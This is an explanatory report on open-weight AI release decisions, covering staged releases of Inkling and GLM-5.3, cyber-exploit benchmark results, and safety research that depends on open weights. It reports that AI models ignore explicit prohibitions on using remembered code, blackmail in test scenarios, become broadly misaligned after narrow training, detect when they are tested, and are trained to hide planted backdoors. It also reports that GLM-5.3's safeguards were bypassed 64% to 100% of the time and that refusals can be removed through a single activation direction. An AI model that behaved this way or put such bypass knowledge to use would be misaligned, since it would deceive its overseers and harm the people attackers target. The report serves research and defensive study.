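- **Fine-tuning for vetted defenders** lets them build their own protective tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
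- **Access to the model's internals for vetted safety researchers** lets them study how it fails, much as engineers crash-test cars.
- **Monitored access for the public** shows how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still respond.

Hosted fine-tuning matters most to this plan. On Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, customers use their own data and training methods, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company accepts that this allows worse misuse than ordinary API access, but it can monitor customers and cut them off. It thinks customers still get most of the benefits of openness. That is true for a business that wants a model adapted to its work, but much less true for a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere.

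The company also has a commercial interest in this step. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was not trying to make money from Inkling and earned its revenue from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. While a model's weights are closed, anyone who wants to customise it has to use Tinker.

Access to a model's internals is the hardest step to control. If researchers receive a copy of the weights, one of them can leak it, as happened with the first LLaMA models. To prevent this, the developer would have to let researchers work with the model on the developer's own machines, using tools that show its internal activity but don't let anyone copy the weights.

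The company wants to move through these steps quickly, because defenders gain little from practising on a model that newer ones have already overtaken. But it doesn't treat the steps as a fixed sequence that must end with open weights.

### When waiting pays

Waiting to publish a model's weights is worthwhile when it reduces expected harm by more than the benefit users lose in the meantime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing the weights today would cause 100 units of expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability). Defenders can already use the model through an API, so the expected harm from publishing falls as they make repairs. Users lose 15 units of benefit for each month of delay, because hosted access gives them only part of what the weights would.

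| Delay (invented figures) | Expected harm | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 60 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 2 months | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 months | 30 | 70 | 45 | 25 |

The best delay is two months, since a third month would avoid only 10 more units of harm and lose 15 units of benefit. If nobody could use the model during the delay, each month might lose 45 units of benefit, more than the harm that even the first month would avoid. The harm would also fall more slowly, because defenders couldn't use the model either. The best argument for the intermediate steps is that they speed up repairs and reduce the benefit lost by waiting.

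Now suppose a rival publishes comparable weights after one month. Attackers then have what they need, so further waiting avoids nothing. A developer that responds by publishing at once has gained 25 units instead of 30. If it sits out the full two months, it gains only 10, because it has avoided 40 units of harm and given up 30 of benefit. If the rival publishes on the first day, a developer that still waits two months loses 30. (The losses would be smaller if users could switch to the rival's model.)

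This is a reason to review the delay whenever a rival publishes, rather than fix its length in advance. But if every developer publishes as soon as a competitor does, the least cautious developer sets the date for all, and small risks can add up across releases.

A short delay can also be worthwhile because it gives testers time to finish. Suppose testers have a 5% chance of finding an ability that would do 400 units of net harm. Waiting a week for the result is worth 0.05 × 400 = 20 units, compared with about 3.5 units lost to the delay. The delay has this value only if the developer would withhold the weights after a bad result.

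How fast the harm falls is the hardest number to estimate. A month of access can lead to many software patches, but defences in biology take far longer, so a short delay there would be useful mainly for testing.

### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines applied the plan to its next generation. On 5 November 2026, it launched a model with 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active, but kept the weights closed at first (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The public could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker from that day, but customers could not download their fine-tuned versions until the company released the weights. It planned to release them the following week, once external safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) were complete.

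This is a stronger commitment than Moonshot made for Kimi K3, whose eleven-day gap did not depend on any safety test. Still, announcing the timing before the testers have finished suggests the company expected them to find nothing serious. A week may be enough to complete a set of tests, but it gives defenders very little time to prepare.

A longer delay may not have been necessary. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) calculated that the model would, once released, be the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, which means Chinese developers already had open models at least as good. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat it on four of the five coding and research tests where Thinking Machines listed scores for both models. In terms of the example, rivals had published first, so a longer delay would have avoided little harm.

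The company soon added a much smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, with about 26 billion weights. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) presented it on 20 November as a model for people to run on their own machines. A developer that counts ease of use as part of the risk has to weigh how easily people can run a small model against its weaker abilities.

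### Green, yellow and red

In their November framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues cite the Thinking Machines essay and offer a more formal version of a similar idea. They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or retrained for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of their effects |
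| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for example through an API or access for vetted researchers |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a severe risk, such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

To place a model, a developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what they could make it do after fine-tuning, and how much harm society could absorb. The last factor corresponds to Thinking Machines' question about readiness. A model can therefore move from yellow to green without changing, if society's defences improve. It would have to be green before the developer published its weights, because most of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable stop working once someone downloads the weights.

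The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below them need only simplified tests. Inkling had four outside testers, so it probably got more scrutiny than this would require. But the best closed models keep improving, so an equally dangerous model would qualify for lighter testing a year later, even if defences had not improved.

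Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than selling access does. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research test Inkling for it anyway, and judged the model well below the most capable models in that area.

### Who judges, and what would stop a release

The framework at least has a red zone, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that its plan is not a complete standard for release. The company has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes in a model should halt progress, or how to measure readiness. It promised a fuller framework with conditions for stopping, but in November it still pointed to the July essay to explain how it was releasing Inkling 2 Small.

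Readiness is the vaguest of these. Few people would have called open-source software ready in late May, when maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. But the plan sets no threshold for readiness and doesn't specify whose software should count. Tse and colleagues don't solve this either, since they recommend judging their four considerations together instead of testing each separately.

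For now, the developer makes that judgement. Outside testers examined Inkling, but Thinking Machines drew the conclusion and chose to publish. The testers are also poorly placed to judge whether hospitals have patched their systems or whether DNA suppliers screen their customers. A government body such as AISI could assess this more credibly, and several developers could then use the same assessment.

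Thinking Machines is funding research into some of the missing measurements. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant. The suggested topics include how to estimate worst-case and marginal risk, whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning, and whether training can improve a model's defensive skills more than its offensive ones. Until researchers have better answers, two careful developers could apply the "most open option" rule to the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

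Thinking Machines could remove some of this uncertainty before its next release by publicly stating what test result would lead it to withhold the weights. It might commit to delaying release if a retrained version helped with biological weapons substantially more than the best existing open model, and to not releasing the weights if the model scored above a fixed limit. Meta has already published numerical limits for hacking, so this is practical in at least one field. Inkling and Inkling-Small both passed their assessments, so neither release showed what result would count as failing.

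## GLM-5.3: a two-week delay on safety grounds

Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2 had helped Hugging Face investigate its July breach, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It ran the model on its own servers, gave selected security partners access first, and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Z.AI said it was delaying the weights for safety because GLM-5.3 had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, whereas Moonshot had held back Kimi K3's weights for technical reasons. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August.

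Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Concordia AI has ties to Z.AI, and the two published a risk framework together three months later.

### An ability Z.AI only partly intended

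GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, with 40 billion active for each token. Artificial Analysis ranked it level with Kimi K3 in general ability, though it is about a quarter of K3's size, which makes it much easier to run. Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces and earns a reward when it succeeds.

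Z.AI needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. Another agent graded the attempts. Z.AI counted a grader's verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one.

Some of the training tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws, so Z.AI expected it to get better at finding them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company did not intend it to improve so much at building exploits. Z.AI reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, where a model finds a flaw in a program's source code and confirms it by triggering an error. On ExploitBench, the company reported 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

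Z.AI called these abilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes. The word fits the exploits better than the flaw-finding, because Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws. Even the exploits should not have been a complete surprise, since an exploit usually begins by triggering a flaw.

OpenAI found that gpt-oss barely improved at hacking after extra training, but the jump also makes that result less reassuring. Z.AI more than doubled an exploit score through later training alone, using a much larger and more varied set of tasks. Few criminals could copy that effort, but another AI company probably could, starting from GLM-5.2's public weights. A worst-case fine-tuning test of GLM-5.2 would have had to be very ambitious to predict GLM-5.3's abilities.

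### What Z.AI did with the two weeks

At the launch, Z.AI described three layers of protection, according to Baptista and Chen: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme.

Of these measures, only the training would be released with the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people changed or used the model after the release.

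Z.AI's plans for safety testing are much better documented than the results. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) mentions additional safety testing. Neither names a test, a pass mark or anything Z.AI changed in the model. The behavior of the published weights is therefore the best evidence of what the delay achieved.

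*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran the official download through 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none of the tasks. Z.AI had designed the safeguards to permit authorised security testing, so some of the tasks may have passed as legitimate. But Anthropic also found the safeguards easy to bypass. If Z.AI strengthened the refusals during the delay, it did not strengthen them enough to hinder a determined attacker. It doesn't seem to have removed the sensitive functions from the download either, since Irregular's copy could still carry out whole attacks.

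The delay may have done more for defenders. By launch day, Z.AI's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six Chinese security firms and laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in the work. Sources differ on how serious the flaws were. Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high in severity, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 as medium to high.

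Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It argued that small security teams should have such tools too, and that a few closed developers should not control them. But the serious flaws reported under Project Glasswing had taken two weeks to patch on average, so if a partner found a similar flaw in the second week of Z.AI's delay, the weights would usually have been public before the fix was ready.

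The delay did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights. Z.AI published its weights on 26 August under the MIT licence. People had already been using Flash on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, but Z.AI revealed only that week that the two were the same model. At half a byte per weight, Flash would take up about 160 gigabytes, compared with 377 for the full model, so more people can run it.

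Flash may have needed the same caution. The French site Le Fil IA (2026), in an automated summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic got Flash to assemble a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.AI's API prices. If that is right, Z.AI released Flash, which could also build serious attacks, two days before the two-week safety delay for GLM-5.3 ended.

The framework Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI in November sets a stricter test than the one the company described in August. Making a model better at refusing harmful requests would not move it into the framework's green zone, because a developer has to assume that someone will remove that safeguard.

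### What CAISI and Anthropic found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems. When CAISI ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, counting the best of three tries at each task.

CAISI had earlier recorded 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. The scores suggest that the two models were close, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion on 29 September by a different method. The scores don't establish that GLM-5.3 was better, because the two runs may have differed in the number of tries.

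Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. The gap is too small to rank the models. If both had the same true success rate and every attempt were independent, a gap of six or more would occur over half the time.

By September, though, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model. In its own comparison, Z.AI placed GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench. Z.AI also reported a separate timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The gap between them therefore grew from 76 tasks at two hours to 117 at six.

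Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even the lower rate leaves very little protection, because an attacker can try again. If the tries were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.36³ ≈ 0.95).

Claude had an advantage in this comparison because Anthropic can filter requests to a hosted model. That advantage is what matters to someone deciding which model to misuse. Anthropic had some interest in the result, since it competes with Z.AI and had predicted in April that abilities like Mythos Preview's would spread. But CAISI's figures support Anthropic's finding on GLM-5.3's ability, and Irregular's tests support the finding on the safeguards.

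### Why one model scores 84%, 54% and 12%

| Test | Who ran it | What the figure counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Z.AI | Known flaws found and triggered | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Z.AI | Average share of the available points | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench | Japan's AI Safety Institute | The same, one try per task | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
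| ExploitBench | CAISI | The same, best of three tries | About 61% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% in an earlier run |
| Exploit attempts | Anthropic | Attempts that ended in a complete exploit | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Simulated attacks | Irregular | Scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

CyberGym covers the earliest stage of an attack, and it no longer separates the best models. GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a percentage point of one another. A model can also trigger an error without finding a flaw that matters. According to noze, the benchmark's paper reports that people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

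A model may also have memorized the answers to a test built on known flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly forbade using remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the finding casts more doubt on the benchmark than on how GLM-5.3 compares with its rivals.

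ExploitBench gives partial credit. A model can earn up to 16 points on each of the 41 tasks, and arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, earns all 16. A model that got halfway on every task would score 50% without completing a single exploit, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing one. CAISI's report on K3 shows this by also listing how many tasks each model reached each milestone on.

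Japan's AI Safety Institute published a similar breakdown for GLM-5.3 on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model averaged 8.34 points and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks. Those seven earned 112 of its roughly 342 points, so about two-thirds of the score came from attacks that fell short of full control.

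The last steps matter a great deal for security. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was that it could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack. Anthropic's 12% measures only complete attacks, so it is naturally much lower than Z.AI's 54.4%.

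Anthropic's percentage also doesn't show how many different flaws the model could exploit. The 410 attempts are consistent with ten tries at each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If so, the 50 successes could have come from five flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited every time or from 40 that it exploited about once each. The difference matters to an attacker with one particular target. The Japanese result of seven successes in 41 single tries is 17%, which is compatible with a true rate of 12% in so small a sample.

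Small changes in the test set-up can matter more than any of this. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The logs showed that the model had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, which mainly governed how the test software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. It could not tell how much each change had contributed. A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that the new model was safer than the old one.

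Anyone who downloads the weights can make adjustments like these, so the institute warned against treating a low score as proof that an open model lacks an ability. It also warned against overinterpreting the high score, because the test ran Chrome's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that a real browser puts around it, and the flaws were already public.

The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each of the seven exploits that achieved arbitrary code execution. A criminal group could easily afford that, but it would still need a way past the browser's other defences and a target that had not installed the patch.

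### Brockman's warning and Lambert's reply

On 17 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the industry's letter defending open weights less than a month earlier, and its own test models had recently broken into Hugging Face.

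*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the threat might not justify the alarm, because Kimi K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. That was reasonable in August, but Kimi K3 is a different model, and GLM-5.3 has since achieved arbitrary code execution in seven cases.

On 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, replied that little serious harm had been seen. Both he and Brockman could be right, because Brockman had made a prediction and Lambert was describing the record so far. Lambert's point is weaker evidence against the warning if much of the harm would not have become public by then.

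Some attacks have. Besides the break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker's tool ran on a DeepSeek model, there are at least two other reports:

- In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is the software that directs a model, and it can be open source while the model behind it is closed, so this may not be a case of open weights at all.
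- Attackers have installed open-weight models on cloud machines they had hijacked, according to the Japanese institute's report. This gives them an unsupervised model and leaves the victim with the computing bill.

None of these cases is known to involve GLM-5.3. The attack on Taiwan came before the model's weights were public, the South Korean tool used another developer's model, and 日本時事新聞 does not name the models on the hijacked machines. The record contains no disaster, which supports Lambert, but it also shows that attackers were already using open models, or trying to, before they had one this capable.

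The best-documented AI attacks involve closed models, but this reflects who can observe the attacks more than which models attackers prefer. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two accounts from Anthropic, one of them about the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. Anthropic could describe these attacks because the attackers had used its servers. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware leaves Z.AI no such record. The victim may find traces of the intrusion, but a working exploit looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

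An absence of reported attacks rules out less when fewer attacks become public. Suppose the public learns of one in ten serious attacks that use a given model, and learns which model was used. Thirty such attacks would then produce no reports only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so an absence of reports would be good evidence that there had been fewer than 30. If the public learns of only one in a hundred, there could have been nearly 300 attacks with no reports. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one. It is probably low for open models, and lower still in the first weeks, before victims have finished investigating.

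Whether harm gets reported also depends on the kind of harm. If an attack shut down a power grid or a hospital network, people would notice at once, even if nobody could identify the model. Lambert's observation is therefore fairly strong evidence that publishing such weights does not lead to catastrophe within weeks, but weak evidence against a steady rise in ordinary break-ins. Saxe expects the change to look more like that rise, with criminals managing teams of hacking agents through the stages of an intrusion.

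A rise of that kind could show up in data even if no one can identify the model used. If open models make exploits easy to produce, attackers should exploit more newly patched flaws, and do so sooner after each patch appears. Security agencies and companies keep lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Comparing those lists from before and after 28 August would test Brockman's prediction better than waiting for a victim to name GLM-5.3. However, closed models were improving over the same months and could produce the same trend.

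## Safety research that depends on open weights

The July 2026 letter argued that AI may be safer if many people can examine open models. Existing safety studies give this claim mixed support. Some would have been impossible without an open model, but one of the best-known results came from a closed one.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading closed model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

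Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness inside six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then scored new prompts by how far the activations pointed along that direction.

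Given one real conversation and one benchmark prompt, the score from each model's best layer ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness, according to a judge model, and the internal score barely predicted which answers did. Someone using these models through an API would have seen only the answers and missed the internal signal.

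Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so the score may partly measure style. A random direction did not separate the prompts in the same way, but this doesn't rule out that possibility.

The team also examined the Olmo 3 models at several stages of training, which was possible because their developer publishes the intermediate versions. The base models already separated tests from real use to some extent. The separation grew when the developer first trained them on example answers, then stayed about the same through later training. This part of the study required the intermediate weights as well as those of the finished model.

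### Checking a closed developer's method

Anthropic uses a related technique on Claude. It adds a "steering vector" to the model's activations to suppress evaluation awareness, then checks whether the model behaves worse. Researchers at AISI tried the method on GLM-5, an earlier open model from Z.AI, according to Smith's AI-generated summary in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. They used a scenario where the model could blackmail someone.

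For comparison, they also made vectors unrelated to testing. One came from a pair of sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, and it changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector meant to suppress awareness of testing. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model often wrote that it was being tested, and it did not blackmail anyone.

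If a vector about bookshelves can do this, worse behavior after steering doesn't prove that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. The AISI researchers still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting something real. In a Claude system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic reported that random controls had much smaller effects. The results may differ because of the models or the controls. Running the bookshelf vector on Claude would help settle this, but only Anthropic can do that or let someone else do it.

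Public weights also make it easier to check new results. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that the open model Qwen3.6-27B behaved worse in some scenarios when researchers steered it towards expecting a machine to grade its work. A reader reproduced the results with separate code and shared further experiments in the post's comments.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

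Emergent misalignment was discovered without open weights. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's closed GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions mostly unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, so a team working only with small open models might have missed it.

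The researchers then used an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to study how the misalignment develops. They tested the model every ten training steps to measure how likely it was to choose misaligned answers. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge clearly on these questions after about 40 steps. Their coding had diverged earlier, and they kept improving at their coding task afterwards, so stopping the training early would not be a reliable fix. The base version also became misaligned, so a developer's safety training can't be the sole cause. Developers of closed models rarely let customers fine-tune a base model.

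Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) needed access to model activations for *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning six open models, they measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal space. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question would probably be less accurate. But a developer could use the method to look for side effects before training a model.

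They also found a problem with the earlier idea that different misaligned models share one internal "misalignment direction" that developers could remove. They identified the direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from another copy trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned.

Other teams have had trouble reproducing the original effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest sizes, and another that found rates well under 1%. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training versions of a model with only 3 billion weights on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

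The training data may explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues changed the format of the data while keeping its content, and the effect fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. This work is some of the best evidence for the letter's claim, because many teams could test a famous result and find where it doesn't hold.

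### Models with planted flaws

To test a detection method, researchers need models with known flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations. The researchers trained each behavior into the model in two ways, and used two methods to teach the model not to confess to it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

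An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set:

- With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time.
- With its best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, it succeeded 58.0% of the time.
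- With a vector meant to make the suspect model more honest, it succeeded only 22.3% of the time, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

Tools that read or changed the models' internals did worse overall than the best tools that only sent text. This weakens the argument that auditors always need to look inside a model. But the best tool fed the model raw text without the usual chat format, which a hosted chat service may not allow. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access) failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. On the hardest models to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

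In this study, open weights mattered most for building and sharing the models. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic and could presumably have planted flaws in Claude, but others could have downloaded the modified models only if Anthropic had published Claude's weights. Because the team used Llama, anyone can test a new detection tool on the same 56 models. A popular open model also becomes more useful as researchers build tools for it, and the team used tools for reading Llama's activations that another company, Goodfire, had already published.

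### Finding a backdoor without running the model

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase, which a tester is unlikely to type by chance. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches the weights for the phrase instead, using a statistic that ranks every token in the model's vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

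The models were tiny, and one was the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty for making the trigger detectable by the test. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model, but not in the overall ranking.

This kind of check would most help people who download altered models from strangers. It can't be done through an API, and the uploader has no reason to be honest about the result. Other methods may miss some backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of public models whose developers planted harmless triggers for safety research. The triggers worked through the same circuits the models normally use to process language, so a detector that looks for unusual activity could miss them.

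### Do the results apply to the strongest models?

Larger models don't always behave like smaller ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context to recognise a test. A large model might therefore recognise a test that a small model mistakes for a normal chat because of its format. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that steering works over a narrower range of strengths in larger models.

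Some findings seem to partly carry over. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests during post-training. This fits the increase Heidari and colleagues saw in Olmo, although most of that increase came at the first step.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted their flaws through narrow fine-tuning, which they warn may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops by itself over a long training run. A tool that finds 58% of the planted flaws could do much worse on a naturally misaligned model.

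Large open models reduce the problem of scale. For example, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine steering methods on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But few researchers can afford experiments on models this large. Heidari and colleagues left two of their six models out of the steering experiments to save computing, and the larger of those two had only 49 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

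### What attackers can learn

Some of this research also shows people how to weaken safeguards. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses harmful requests. This helps researchers understand refusals, but anyone with the weights can use it to turn refusals off. Khilar's paper likewise gives someone planting a backdoor a good idea of what to hide.

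The extra harm is probably modest for open models, since people could already remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning, but it may matter more for closed ones. If a trick for getting past refusals works on both kinds of model, an attacker can develop it on an open model, where no one is watching, and then use it on a closed one. The better research on open models carries over to closed models, the more it may help attackers as well.

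### Deeper access without publication

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read answers. No one can test every possible input, and black-box auditors can't study a model separately from its filters. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access.

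But developers can let auditors study a model's internals without publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues described "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it. They could read activations, fine-tune the model and use its internals to design stronger attacks. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, methods and internal test results, which most open-weight developers don't publish. An auditor given all this could learn more than someone who downloads the weights.

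*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) replied that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit and has its own advantages, including fewer security risks. It also considered when auditors need more access, which AuditBench suggests depends on the type of flaw.

**Hosted fine-tuning** was enough to discover emergent misalignment and to do part of the work in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In that paper, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned and found that training on number sequences it had written could make another model misaligned. But a service that screens training data for misuse might well reject the thousands of examples of insecure code used to discover emergent misalignment, whatever the researcher's purpose.

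Researcher access programmes, such as the one Thinking Machines has proposed, could support most of the work on activations. But researchers would have less independence, because the developer chooses who gets in and may control what they publish. OpenAI reviewed METR's account of the gpt-oss tests before it was published. A developer might also hesitate to admit a team that wanted to show that the developer's main safety test was unreliable.

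Government testers can access models that nobody else outside the company has seen. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four closed models would sabotage safety research, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI later ran similar tests on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. But developers decide how much testers can see. Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. As of early 2026, the UK had not passed a law requiring such evaluations, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

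| Research | Least access it needs | Does it need public weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that narrow training misaligns a model | Hosted fine-tuning | No |
| Reading evaluation awareness | Activations, on the developer's machines | No, but they let one team compare many developers' models |
| Following misalignment through training | Checkpoints, answer probabilities and a base model | No, but few closed developers offer all three |
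| Testing the strongest model before launch | An agreement with its developer | No |
| Checking a developer's method without its permission | A comparable model that it doesn't control | Yes |
| Giving everyone the same flawed models to test | Copies that anyone can download | Yes |
| Checking a downloaded model for a backdoor | The weights of that copy | The copy is already public |

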